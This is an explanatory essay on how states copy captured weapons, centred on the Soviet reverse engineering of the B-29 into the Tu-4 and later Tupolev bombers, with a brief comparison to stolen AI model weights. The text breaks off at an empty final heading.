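# Copying a captured weapon and learning to innovate: the historical cases and the comparison with stolen AI model weights

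## What a captured weapon gives and what it leaves out

States have often obtained a rival's weapon, by capture, purchase or theft, and then built it themselves. Engineers call this reverse engineering. They work back from a finished object to the drawings, materials and methods a factory needs to make it again. The Soviet Union did this in the 1940s with the American B-29 bomber. The question is whether a country that takes a rival's best weapon also gains the ability to make the next one. This matters because the original maker keeps designing new weapons while the copier is still studying the old one. People who worry about the theft of advanced AI models now ask the same question about those models.

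A captured weapon is a finished object, separate from the knowledge and industry that produced it. How much the captor gains depends on what it wants to do with the weapon and what its own engineers already knew.

### Four levels of capability

A country may be able to operate a weapon, reproduce it, modify it, or design a better one. These levels of ability are far apart. Most people can use a refrigerator, for example, but few could build or improve one.

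Almost anyone can operate a refrigerator. The owner can plug it in, set the thermostat and replace a worn door seal without knowing what a compressor does. To reproduce the refrigerator, a factory has to make a compressor whose piston fits its cylinder to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and join the tubing well enough to hold the gas for fifteen years. That is hard, but the factory doesn't need to know why the designer chose a particular length of tubing, because it can copy the length.

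Suppose a law bans the gas and the factory has to modify the machine to use another. The new gas may not mix with the old lubricating oil, and the compressor would then wear out. The narrow tube that meters the flow is also probably the wrong length for the new pressures, and an engineer who has only ever copied that tube has no basis for choosing a new length. Designing a refrigerator that beats everything on sale is harder still, because the designer has no finished example to measure and must choose among many possible machines, most of them worse than the existing one.

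An article in the Indian Defence Review set out the same four levels for arms-making nations and treated them as steps that every aspiring leader must climb in order. It said that a nation that can only reproduce weapons still imports a fairly high share of their content, while a nation at the top imports nothing, including software. The levels seem correctly ranked by difficulty, but the requirements are too strict. A buyer can often modify a weapon by fitting its own radio or missile years before it could build the whole weapon, and Sweden designs its own fighter, the Gripen, around an American engine.

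Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, used a finer scale of eight categories. It runs from duplicative imitation, in which a factory takes a foreign product almost straight into production, to radical innovation, which needs breakthroughs in both the components and how they fit together. They place reverse engineering well above duplication, under "creative adaptation", because it takes considerable research. A factory that copies a weapon without its maker's help is therefore doing research, even if the copy looks identical to the original.

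Many producers still get no further than reproduction. *Dependent production and exports in the third tier* (Krause, 1992) describes a class of arms-making states that want to escape their dependence on foreign suppliers and mostly fail. Some of them still import the critical subsystems and receive little or none of the knowledge they would need to go beyond copying.

### Process knowledge and tacit knowledge

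Much of what the owner of a thing still needs in order to make it is process knowledge, the knowledge of how to make something reliably. This includes alloys, heat treatment, tolerances, tooling and inspection. For example, a laboratory can find out which elements are in the steel shaft of the refrigerator's compressor, and in what proportions. But the steel's hardness also depends on how hot the maker heated it and how fast it cooled. A metallurgist with a microscope can infer only part of that history, so the copier has to work out the rest by trial and error.

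Measuring one shaft also gives only one diameter, say 20.01 millimetres, while the original drawing gave a range of acceptable diameters. The copier has to guess whether a shaft of 20.03 millimetres would run for years or jam within a week. If the guess is too generous, machines fail in service, and if it is too strict, the factory throws away good parts.

A manufacturer can write down furnace temperatures and tolerances, and usually does, but documents do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people hold from experience. The classic account is Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), which begins from the observation that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep his balance without being able to explain how, even if his theory of it is entirely wrong. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small movements and clues while attending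 to the whole, and that the performance fails if he turns his attention to the details.

He thought recognition worked the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until he has learnt to apply it at the bedside. A factory inspector who can see that a weld looks wrong has much the same kind of skill as an experienced doctor.

Filming a skilled worker and writing down each movement of the job always gives an incomplete account of the skill. Polanyi granted that such studies help with training, but a learner who has mastered every movement still has to find the knack of putting them together. He argued that people can still teach skills because the pupil discovers, by his own intelligent effort, something that the teacher was unable to tell him.

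People easily overlook this last point when they cite tacit knowledge as a defence against copying. If pupils can close the gap, a rival's engineers can too. A copier who lacks the tacit knowledge loses time and scraps parts, and how much depends on how good its people are.

### Ways of getting hold of a weapon

A captured weapon is often damaged, is usually the only example, and comes with nobody who can explain it. Engineers can measure its layout, analyse its materials and, if it still runs, test its performance. It also proves that such a weapon can be built, and it spares the copier some designs that would not have worked. But it contains no record of which alternatives the designer rejected, or why.

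A purchased sample is better than a captured one because the buyer can order several, with handbooks and spare parts. The buyer can then test one until it fails and compare measurements of the others to roughly estimate the tolerances. Cheung and colleagues point out that reverse engineering a legitimately acquired product is widely accepted. But export controls make weapons much harder to buy, especially for a potential adversary.

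Stolen documents can contain information that no measurement of a weapon can recover, such as the permitted range of a dimension, the furnace schedule, the test results, and sometimes the reason for a choice. The thief still has to decide whether to believe the documents and needs workers who can do what they describe. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment, based on classified Soviet papers, which found that Western documents and hardware were benefiting more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s. The agency judged that stolen technology could save up to two years on a project at an advanced stage and up to five on one at an earlier stage. These are upper limits from an intelligence service describing its main opponent, and they combine the effects of documents and hardware. Still, it makes sense that stolen technology helps more when engineers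 have yet to make most of their choices.

Specialists have tacit knowledge that objects and papers don't contain. A victor may capture them, or a government may hire them. China recruited hundreds of Russian defence scientists and engineers after the Soviet collapse, mostly in the 1990s. But each specialist knows his own part of the work, and the designer of a guidance system may never have seen its coils being wound in the factory. Captives also have reasons to withhold some of what they know.

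In principle, a copier gets the most from a licence with technical help, under which the original's maker supplies drawings, machine tools, training and visiting experts. China's experience with the Spey, a British jet engine made by Rolls-Royce, shows how much a copier can still fail to acquire this way. According to Cheung and colleagues, the Xian Aero-Engine Company signed a licence in 1975, acquired sophisticated lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. It then agreed to assemble only ten engines, four from parts it made itself and the rest from British kits.

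The Chinese side believed it could copy the engine by taking apart a few samples and examining them in detail. It kept the Rolls-Royce experts out of the production halls, and their Chinese counterparts visited them at their hotels to ask questions. The baffled advisers pointed out that a factory masters an engine by producing it in series, and ten engines taught Xian very little about production. In the second half of the 1990s, the Chinese authorities began working more closely with Rolls-Royce, including through a joint factory for engine components. China reportedly obtained a further licence in 2001 and announced the certification of its own version, the Qinling, two years later. Series production began only in the late 2000s.

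The tiny production run was one of several causes. Money was short, the Cultural Revolution had disrupted the industry, and the leadership had given priority to nuclear weapons and missiles. But having drawings, machines and trained staff from the start was not enough for Xian.

### Absorptive capacity

Xian lacked absorptive capacity, the prior skill and industry that let an organisation use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it for firms as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Some of their evidence concerns individuals. Students who had already learnt the programming language Pascal picked up another, Lisp, much more effectively than students new to programming. Firms that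 do their own research make better use of other people's, and manufacturing experience also helps.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy instead of doing research. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is harder to learn, and is irrelevant only if anyone can absorb that knowledge without special expertise. Advanced weapons require a great deal of expertise, and *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) argues, against much of the literature on rising powers, that their growing complexity has made them harder to imitate.

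A firm also cannot gain the capacity to use outside knowledge simply by hiring. Much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, including its routines and who knows what, and newcomers learn that only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal also stress that one well-informed person is of limited use if his colleagues cannot follow him, as may well happen with a captured specialist.

They call the extreme case lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to tell which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to start investing again. If it does notice, catching up now costs more than keeping up would have. The theory is about profit-seeking firms. A government can avoid the problem of not noticing, since seeing a rival's weapon is reason enough to order a programme at almost any price, but it still has to spend money and years gaining the experience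 it lacks.

It is less clear whether absorbing foreign technology prepares a country to originate its own. Cohen and Levinthal drew on psychology to argue that the capacities to absorb and to create are much alike, because both grow out of prior knowledge. If so, a country that copies seriously is already some way towards designing for itself. But they add that repetition makes a firm better at what it already does without giving it the variety of knowledge that new things require. Cheung and colleagues call the two capacities "very different in nature", though overlapping, and hold that original work also needs universities, research institutes and rules that reward discovery. On their view, a country could become a superb copier without learning to create anything original.

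### Model weights and the training recipe

In the AI case the artifact is a computer file containing the model weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up most of a modern AI model. Software combines these numbers with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly using enormous amounts of data. Anyone with the trained weights, the right software and suitable chips can then run the model. The training recipe, meaning the data, algorithms, settings and sequence of steps used to produce the weights, is spread across code, internal documents and the heads of the staff. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, reckons that a thief who has only the weights learns the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations, and not much else about how the developer made it. RAND, an American research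 organisation, has called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, because large investments in data, algorithms and computing power went into them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever holds the file can run the model and train it further straight away. It adds that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, but can then serve for several generations of models. People compare the theft of weights with the capture of a weapon because in both cases the taker gets a working product of somebody else's long and expensive effort, while much of the knowledge behind it may stay with its makers.

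## How the B-29 was turned into the Tu-4

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. It had pressurised cabins, remotely controlled guns, and radar that could find a target through cloud. The programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

The Soviet air force had no bomber comparable to the B-29. In the spring of 1945 it had only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of them outmoded and unreliable Pe-8s, according to *Made in the U.S.S.R*, an account in Smithsonian magazine by the museum curator Von Hardesty. Moscow had asked for heavy bombers three times under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, and Washington had refused each time.

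### Three bombers and a wreck

In July 1944 a B-29 named Ramp Tramp ran into trouble on a raid over Japanese-held Manchuria and landed near Vladivostok, in the Soviet Far East. Two more, the General H. H. Arnold Special and the Ding Hao!, landed there in November. A fourth crashed near Khabarovsk after its crew baled out, and Soviet teams collected the wreckage. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war against Japan, so it interned the aircraft and their crews. It secretly let the crews leave through Iran but kept the bombers, and the US government did not press the matter because it wanted good relations with Moscow.

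Soviet engineers now had three B-29s that could fly. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that they also found flight and maintenance manuals in one of them. The manuals were very helpful to pilots but less useful to the people who had to manufacture the bomber.

Operating the B-29 was fairly easy. Semyon Reidel, a naval pilot and engineer who knew English, worked with a dictionary and a group of technicians to relabel every switch. He first flew the aircraft in January 1945, after a few weeks of study. His two colleagues, whose English was weaker, had two days to inspect it before he tested them, and one of them was flying as captain within days. The navy sent Moscow an enthusiastic report. But much of what had impressed its officers, including the light alloys, pressurised cabins and electronics, was beyond what Soviet industry could make.

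### From one aircraft to 40,000 drawings

On 6 June 1945 the Soviet government ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29 and get it into production. The aviation ministry issued detailed instructions two weeks later, which is probably why Smithsonian magazine dates the programme from 22 June. Stalin also cancelled the Samolet 64, a bomber Tupolev had designed himself. Tupolev thought copying the B-29 was foolish, but Stalin had already jailed him once, in the late 1930s, and Tupolev took the job.

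*История отечественной авиапромышленности* (Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues, 2011), an archival history of the Russian aircraft industry, describes how the ministry divided the work. Tupolev's bureau had to separate the bomber into its main sections, record the exact shape of its outer surfaces, and send the equipment to the factories that would copy it. An institute for aviation materials had to study every structural material and order those that no Soviet factory yet made. Three other institutes handled the engines, the aerodynamics and strength, and the instruments. The ministry wanted the first copy ready for testing in June 1946.

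Tupolev's team chose to dismantle the General H. H. Arnold Special and put it in the only hangar large enough to hold it, at Moscow's Central Airfield. They grounded the Ding Hao! as a reference so that engineers could see where a loose part belonged. They kept Ramp Tramp flying to gather data and train the test crews.

The engineers took the chosen bomber apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They numbered and labelled every part and marked where each pipe and wire had run. Then they measured, weighed and photographed each part and described it in writing. Military Review's *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4*, a translated Russian article, adds that they used spectral analysis to identify the materials. This method makes a sample give off light, and the colours show which elements are present. The factories still had to work out much of the heat treatment for themselves.

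A thousand draughtsmen turned the measurements into drawings. Smithsonian magazine gives 40,000 drawings and 105,000 parts, while Warfare History Network and others give 105,000 drawings. The lower figure is more likely to be right because it comes from Hardesty's twelve-year investigation with Russian historians. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which covered the publication of that research in January 2001, also gives separate numbers for parts and drawings. Somebody probably later mistook the number of parts for the number of drawings, and other writers repeated it.

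Each part then went to an organisation that had to make it. Smithsonian magazine counts some 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other bodies. Засыпкин and colleagues give a figure of "over 500" factories and institutes when describing the outside suppliers, from steelworks to chemical plants, so the two figures may cover different things.

Tupolev did not want to chase hundreds of suppliers himself, so at his request the government made one senior official in each ministry responsible for that ministry's parts. Officials who missed a deadline had to explain themselves to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. An engineer named Sklyanskiy filled in four cards for every part on order, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the supplier's ministry and the factory. As parts arrived, the design bureau displayed them across two floors, with the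 responsible manager's name beside them and telephone lines to the factories. The system was efficient but frightening to work in, and in the worst periods some people had one day off a month.

Final assembly took place at Plant No. 22 in Kazan, on the Volga, which had to drop all its other work. Засыпкин and colleagues report that the plant created three new workshops, re-equipped thirteen others, moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and installed 400 more. It also sent 106 people to Moscow to work beside Tupolev's designers, so that production methods could be developed alongside the drawings. At the peak, 675 engineers were working on methods and tooling alone. According to Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear history, the manufacturing drawings arrived in April 1946, and the plant then needed ten months to complete the first aircraft, which was finished on 28 February 1947.

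### Inches and millimetres

Boeing's standard sheet for the aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick. No Soviet mill had the rolls or the measuring tools to produce that thickness.

According to Military Review, the team's specialists disagreed over rounding to the nearest convenient metric size. The aerodynamics specialists objected that rounding up to 1.6 millimetres would make the aircraft heavier, and they could then no longer guarantee its speed, range and altitude. The strength specialists would not guarantee that the structure would hold if the team rounded down to 1.5 millimetres.

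For a single sheet, the strength specialists had a much better case. A 1.6-millimetre sheet is only 0.8% thicker and heavier than the 1.5875-millimetre original. A 1.5-millimetre sheet is 5.5% thinner, so it tears under a load about 5.5% smaller. When compressed, it buckles under a load about 16% smaller, because the buckling load of a flat panel varies with the cube of its thickness. But designers faced the same choice in part after part, and if they had rounded up every time, the extra weight would have accumulated.

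Tupolev's engineers therefore stopped rounding and calculated how strong each aluminium part had to be, then chose a Soviet thickness to suit it. This gave the Tu-4 a skin between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The thinnest sheet was half as thick as Boeing's standard one, so it probably replaced lighter sheet that Boeing had used where loads were low. Some areas of the copy were stronger than the original, and the whole aircraft was only about 1% heavier than the B-29, or roughly 320 kilograms on an empty weight of some 32 tonnes.

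The engineers could measure the thickness of the American panel, but they had to work out the load that Boeing had designed it for. They could do so because they already knew how to design large metal aircraft. The Soviet Union had led the world in big bombers in the 1930s.

The wiring raised the same problem but led to a different solution. The American wires, converted to metric, had cross-sections from 0.88 to 41 square millimetres, and few of these matched Soviet sizes. Rounding up made the electrical network 8–10% heavier, while rounding down increased the resistance and caused too much voltage loss. After a long debate, the cable makers copied the American sizes instead.

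Smithsonian magazine reports that Tupolev decided against converting American units, but also that Stalin's acceptance of the metric system was a major concession. The skin and the wires suggest that both are partly true and that the engineers decided case by case, depending on whether it was easier to change the part or the factory that made it.

### Why Stalin forbade changes

Stalin wanted an exact copy because in an aircraft one change forces others. If a designer fits a heavier gun, for example, the turret needs a stronger mounting and a more powerful motor, and the motor needs thicker wires to carry more current. These changes add weight in one place, so something else may have to move to keep the aircraft balanced. Hundreds of factories were working at once, each to its own drawings, so a few such improvements could have left parts that did not fit together.

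The ban also ended arguments with suppliers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that some lobbied for their own products or methods, and that Tupolev held them to the Boeing sample. Some of those Soviet products may well have been as good, but testing them all would have taken time, and the American parts were already known to work together.

The ministry's order nevertheless allowed exceptions from the start. The Tu-4 was to have Soviet engines, and Soviet cannon in place of the American machine guns. It also needed different identification equipment, because an American set would have given the wrong reply to the radio signal that Soviet forces used to avoid shooting down their own aircraft. The order also allowed different batteries and a better American radio. The sets in the interned B-29s were out of date, and the Soviet air force had newer ones in bombers that the United States had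 supplied under Lend-Lease.

Changing the guns was an approved exception, but it still required extra work. Warfare History Network notes that engineers had to redesign the defensive system to take a 23-millimetre cannon, which had a longer range and fired a heavier shell than the American gun. Military Review lists machine guns as the Tu-4's first armament, followed by 20-millimetre cannon and only later by the 23-millimetre type, so the change seems to have come in stages.

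According to well-known stories in the West, Soviet workers copied the B-29 so closely that they reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and even damage from anti-aircraft fire. In 1991, Hardesty interviewed Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who had worked closely with Tupolev, and asked him about these stories. Kerber said they were partly true. The team did copy a patch, and it matched the interior paint exactly. Hardesty considers the story about flak damage an exaggeration.

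Kerber said the engineers copied the patch out of fear. Stalin had ordered an exact copy, and an engineer who left something out might have to justify himself to Beria's police. Reproducing the patch took almost no effort and avoided one possible complaint. Kerber was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, and he was loyal to Tupolev, whose biography he had written and circulated underground. Still, his account fits the rest of the evidence. The same people who copied the patch also changed the skin, the engines and the guns, so they plainly understood which details mattered.

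Sources seem to disagree about which aircraft had the patch. Smithsonian magazine's wording suggests it was Ramp Tramp, while Michel, in *Soviet Bull*, places it on the General H. H. Arnold Special. The Arnold Special seems more likely because the engineers took that aircraft apart and drew it.

### An engine the Soviet Union could already build

The B-29 flew on four Wright R-3350 engines. The engine is usually among the hardest parts of an aircraft to copy, and Tupolev's team avoided copying this one. Arkadiy Shvetsov, a Soviet engine designer, asked to use an engine developed from his own M-71, and Tupolev agreed. That engine, the ASh-73TK, produced about 2,300 horsepower, compared with 2,200 for the American engine.

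Shvetsov could do this because Soviet factories had already been learning from Wright. His bureau had signed a licence agreement with the company before the war, and the M-71 was already close in design to the R-3350. *An American in Moscow*, published by Ingenium, a Canadian museum of science and technology, traces the new engine's cylinders to a Wright type that Soviet factories had built under licence since the late 1930s. The Soviet and American engines were therefore related, and Shvetsov knew their designs well enough to develop another engine based on them. In this one area, the Soviet Union had the absorptive capacity it needed before the first B-29 landed.

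His knowledge did not extend to the engine accessories. A bomber that flies at 10,000 metres needs turbochargers, which use a turbine driven by exhaust gas to compress the thin air before it enters the engine. Soviet industry was far behind in these, so it copied the General Electric turbochargers and their control system without changes. It also copied the carburettors, the magnetos that supply the spark, and the heat-resistant bearings unchanged.

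### What Soviet industry had to learn

Soviet officials had hoped to buy many of the most difficult items from the United States. According to Засыпкин and colleagues, they wanted radars, propellers, wheels, bearings, spark plugs, 60 kinds of instrument and 35 tonnes of stainless steel. But relations were getting worse and the Americans set conditions that Moscow could not meet, so Soviet factories had to make nearly everything themselves. They could not make the large tyres for the landing gear, which Smithsonian magazine reports that agents bought in the West as war surplus.

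The most complex item was the system that controlled the guns. The B-29 had five turrets with two guns each, and any of its five gunners could control several turrets at once from his own seat. A gunner might therefore be 30 metres from the gun he was firing, at a fighter only 300 metres away. If the gun had pointed in the same direction as his sight, its shells would have missed a fighter directly abeam by 30 metres, so the gun had to turn almost six degrees further than the sight. A General Electric analogue computer, which represented angles and distances as electrical quantities, made this correction continuously.

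Soviet industry had never made many of the switches and other parts in this computer. I. I. Toropov, the engineer in charge of it, still got a copy working, which amazed Tupolev and worried Western observers who had thought it beyond Soviet ability. The computer may have been easier to copy than it looked, because engineers could trace its circuits and test each one against the original. A tyre is much simpler to describe, but its strength depends on materials and moulding, which engineers can't trace with a meter.

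The pressurised cabins required a riveting method that kept air from leaking through the seams. A tunnel about 70 centimetres wide joined the forward cabin to the one behind it, and Tupolev, a large man, got stuck in it on his first inspection. The wires needed new insulation, and plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were also a problem because American chemists had developed many of them recently and Soviet plants had no equivalent.

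This was a sharp change for an industry that had spent the war building simple aircraft in huge numbers. Soviet factories had built about 33,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft with a largely unskilled workforce. They had also relaxed their wartime standards because few aircraft survived long enough for durability to matter, and many of their fighters were partly wooden. Equipping one B-29 took twenty times as much labour as making the instruments for a Pe-8, and Засыпкин and colleagues identify this equipment as the main reason the programme fell behind.

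### First flights and early failures

The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947. Smithsonian magazine describes the programme as on schedule, because the flight came just within the two years that Stalin is said to have allowed. Засыпкин and colleagues describe it as a year late, because they go by the date in the ministry's order, which was eleven months before the flight.

That aircraft was still far from a usable bomber. It lacked much of its equipment, and its engines had a service life of 25 hours. In January 1948 two Tu-4s flew 5,000 kilometres from Moscow to Turkestan without landing. Even at 400 kilometres an hour, a flight of that length takes 12.5 hours, so two such flights would have worn out engines with a 25-hour life.

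In August 1947 three Tu-4s flew over an air show at Tushino, near Moscow. Western observers assumed they were the three interned B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared. This was the Tu-70, a passenger version. No passenger B-29 had been interned, so the Soviet Union had evidently built it. The display made the programme look somewhat more advanced than it was, because the Tu-70 could fly only because Tupolev's engineers had fitted it with parts from the dismantled General H. H. Arnold Special.

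The Tu-4 failed repeatedly in testing. Engines overheated and caught fire, propellers ran out of control, and the de-icing system broke down. One pilot landed on a single main wheel because the rest of his landing gear would not extend. Another, A. G. Vasil'chenko, told his crew to jump when an engine caught fire. Nine of the eleven men had left the aircraft when the fire went out, and he landed it safely. Kerber flew from Kazan to Moscow in a Tu-4 whose cabins filled with hot air, and the passengers arrived so drenched in sweat that their hosts cancelled the reception.

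The early B-29 had many of the same faults. Weapons and Warfare puts the life of its first engines at only 15 hours, and Vladimir Rigmant, the director of the Tupolev museum, joked in 2001 that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones". Shvetsov's engine was not a copy of the R-3350, so it seems more likely that both countries were having trouble with a new class of very powerful engine than that the Soviets had copied the flaws along with the design, as CBS News inferred. The propellers may be an exception. Soviet engineers probably had to fix the engine's faults themselves, and it became reliable after several years of improvements.

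The air force accepted its first Tu-4 on 31 March 1948. By then, 59 aircraft that had not passed inspection were standing on the factory airfield at Kazan. The plant delivered only 17 aircraft in 1948 and 120 in 1949. It had evidently learned to build the airframe long before its suppliers could deliver enough working equipment.

American intelligence overestimated how fast the Kazan plant was building Tu-4s. The CIA's *Production of TU-4 Aircraft at Aircraft Plant No. 22 in Kazan* (1952) cited a source who saw workers outdoors fitting engines and guns to bombers that had left the workshops unfinished. The agency's analyst correctly suspected a shortage of parts, but he also took the roughly 70 Tu-4s on the airfield as a sign that the plant was making about that many a month. Nuclear Companion gives the plant's peak output as 15 a month.

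The Tu-4 entered service in 1948, and Ingenium dates its full operational use to mid-1949. By 1950 the Soviet Union had nine regiments of 32 bombers each, and in October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test. Estimates of the total built range from about 600 to nearly 1,300. Nuclear Companion reproduces archive figures by factory and year that add up to 1,296. The often-quoted figure of about 850 may be the size of the fleet during the Korean War, as Smithsonian magazine uses it. The yearly figures are consistent with that, since the three factories had delivered 490 aircraft by the end of 1950 and 911 by the end of 1951.

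## What copying the B-29 did for later Soviet bombers

Tupolev's bureau started designing new aircraft based on the B-29 before it had finished copying the bomber. By the end of 1952 it had flown two transports, two larger piston-engined bombers, and then the Tu-16 and the Tu-95, which looked quite unlike the B-29. The Tu-16 served into the early 1990s, and the Tu-95 still flies.

### Two transports and a longer-ranged Tu-4

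The Tu-70, the airliner that flew over Tushino in 1947, was the closest to the B-29. Its outer wings, tail, undercarriage and engines were all American, according to *Tupolev* (Duffy and Kandalov, 1996), a history co-written by a former deputy head of the bureau. Dmitri Markov, who ran the Tu-4 project from day to day, designed a new pressurised fuselage that sat on top of the wing, and a new centre section to join the two. The Tu-70 first flew in November 1946, six months before the first Tu-4. On its fourth flight an engine caught fire and the crew crash-landed. Engineers eventually traced the fire to a design fault in the American supercharger controls, so they evidently understood the equipment well enough to find a mistake in it.

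The Tu-70 could have flown from Moscow to Vladivostok in under 20 hours with two stops, while the airliner then on the route took more than 32 hours and refuelled nine times. But few Soviet airports had long concrete runways, and the factories were busy with more urgent aircraft. The bureau built only one Tu-70 and later one Tu-75, a military transport with much the same wings and tail. The Tu-75 had Soviet engines and a new cargo hold, with a ramp for loading vehicles and room for 100 paratroopers.

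The Tu-80, which first flew in December 1949, was an attempt to extend the Tu-4's range. The designers kept many Tu-4 parts and a version of the same engine. They made the wing's main beam lighter and stronger, slimmed the engine housings, and lengthened the fuselage by almost four metres. These changes raised the ratio of lift to drag from 17 to 18, so the aircraft had about 6% less drag for the same weight. Its estimated range was about 8,200 kilometres. The government had cancelled it in September, before the first flight, because the Tu-85 was expected to fly much further.

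### The Tu-85

The Tu-85 was the bureau's attempt at a bomber that could reach the United States and return. Its maximum take-off weight was 107 tonnes, compared with 63.5 for the B-29. The first of two prototypes flew on 9 January 1951.

Tupolev's engineers worked on the three things that mainly determine a bomber's range: how much drag it has for its weight, how much fuel its engines burn for the power they deliver, and how much of its take-off weight is fuel.

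Tupolev's engineers designed a new wing for the Tu-85 with TsAGI, the state aerodynamics institute. It spanned 56 metres, compared with 43 for the Tu-4, and had 69% more area, but its proportions hardly changed. The aspect ratio, which is the span squared divided by the area, was about 11.4 for both aircraft. A higher ratio means a more slender wing, which loses less energy to the air that spills around its tips. Boeing had already made the B-29's wing very slender. The Tu-85 also kept a Boeing airfoil, the shape of the wing in cross-section. Its thickness was 22% of the wing's front-to-back width at the root and 9% at the tip.

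The designers still could not just enlarge the old drawings. The Tu-85's span was 30% greater than the B-29's. If every dimension grew by that much, the aircraft's weight would grow by about 120%, because weight depends on volume. The cross-section of each spar would grow by only 69%, so the metal would bear about 30% more stress. The Tu-85's maximum weight was only about 69% greater than the B-29's, so its designers must have reworked the structure, which required understanding the loads on it.

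The engines were new Dobrynin VD-4Ks. Each produced 4,300 horsepower, nearly twice as much as the Tu-4's engine, and had an exhaust turbine that recovered some of the energy a normal engine wastes. Their layout resembled that of the Jumo 222, an unsuccessful German engine. The aircraft carried about 44 tonnes of fuel, or 41% of its maximum take-off weight. It could stay up for 26 hours and so, according to Duffy and Kandalov, had room for a second crew. The remotely controlled gun turrets came from late versions of the Tu-4, with a radar added in the tail to measure the distance to an attacker.

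On 12 September 1951 the first Tu-85 prototype flew 9,020 kilometres, dropping five tonnes of bombs on the way. It landed with enough fuel to have covered 12,018 kilometres in all, so the usual figure of 12,000 kilometres is partly a calculation. The Federation of American Scientists page *Tu-4 BULL* gives the Tu-4's range as 5,400 kilometres with three tonnes of bombs. Duffy and Kandalov put it at 4,900 kilometres with five tonnes, the load the Tu-85 carried. The Tu-85 could therefore fly nearly two and a half times as far with the same load.

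The government approved production at three factories in March 1951. It cancelled the programme later that year.

### Why the copied line ended

While the Tu-85 was in testing, Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters, powered by a copied British engine, were shooting down American B-29s over Korea. These losses showed that the Tu-85 was already too slow, because it was only 60 to 90 kilometres an hour faster than a B-29 and the MiG-15 could exceed 1,000 kilometres an hour.

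The figures below, from Duffy and Kandalov, show how different the next bombers were.

| Aircraft | Wing | Engines | Top speed | Range and bomb load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | straight | four piston | 570 km/h | 4,900 km with 5 tonnes |
| Tu-85 | straight | four piston | 665 km/h | 12,000 km with 5 tonnes |
| Tu-16 (prototype) | swept | two jet | 945 km/h | 4,800 km with 6 tonnes |
| Tu-95 (first production aircraft) | swept | four turboprop | 882 km/h | 15,040 km with 5 tonnes |

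Better engines alone would not have produced these speeds. In 1950 Tupolev's bureau studied a Tu-4 with turboprop engines, in which a gas turbine drives the propeller. According to FAS, the change would have improved performance by only 14–20%, and the bureau dropped the idea.

Much of the problem was the wing. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it can reach the speed of sound while the aircraft is still flying slower, and drag then rises steeply. This happens at a lower flight speed with a thick wing, and the B-29's was very thick at the root. Designers can delay the effect by sweeping the wing back, because it depends mainly on the part of the airflow that crosses the wing at right angles to its leading edge. A wing swept back 35 degrees and flying at 900 kilometres an hour behaves roughly as if it were flying at 740.

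Nobody could have learned this by measuring a B-29. Boeing itself had moved on to a swept-wing jet bomber, the B-47, which first flew in December 1947, only seven months after the first Tu-4.

Tupolev's engineers got their experience of jets and swept wings from a separate series of aircraft. The series began with the Tu-2, a twin-engined bomber that Tupolev had designed in prison. In 1947 they replaced its piston engines with British jets to make the Tu-12, the first Soviet jet bomber. In 1949 they flew the Tu-82, the first Soviet bomber with swept wings. According to Duffy and Kandalov, the Tu-16 combined this work with the experience of large, long-range aircraft that the bureau had gained from the Tu-4 and its descendants. Markov tested several swept wings in TsAGI's wind tunnels before he chose one. The Tu-16 used Aleksander Mikulin's AM-3 engine, which had taken five years to develop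 and gave about three times the thrust of earlier Soviet jets.

The Tu-16 flew in April 1952, but the production version was too heavy to meet its range requirement. The bureau offered its design leaders cash bonuses for every weight saving and went through the whole aircraft, down to the wiring and rivets. It removed 5.5 tonnes, which delayed production by a year. When the engineers copied the B-29, they could compare the weight of each part with Boeing's original. They had no such guide for the Tu-16, so they worked out how much the bomber should weigh partly by trial and error.

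Jet engines of the time burned too much fuel for a return flight to the United States, so Tupolev chose turboprops for the Tu-95. He started from the Tu-85 but gave the new bomber a swept wing and engines of at least 12,000 horsepower, nearly three times as powerful as the Tu-85's. A team of captured engineers from the German firm Junkers designed these engines at Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau. Another bureau developed the propellers, which came in pairs turning in opposite directions. The first prototype flew in November 1952 and crashed the following May after an engine fire, killing its pilot, Aleksei Pereliot. The second did not fly until February 1955.

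The B-29's influence lasted longer in these aircraft's equipment than in their wings or engines. Both had pressurised cabins and remotely controlled guns, which Soviet industry had learned to make for the Tu-4. The Tu-4 also served to test its successors' engines. Mechanics replaced one of its four piston engines with an AM-3 or one of Kuznetsov's turboprops, so the crew could try the new engine in flight with three familiar ones still running.

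### What the Soviet Union gained

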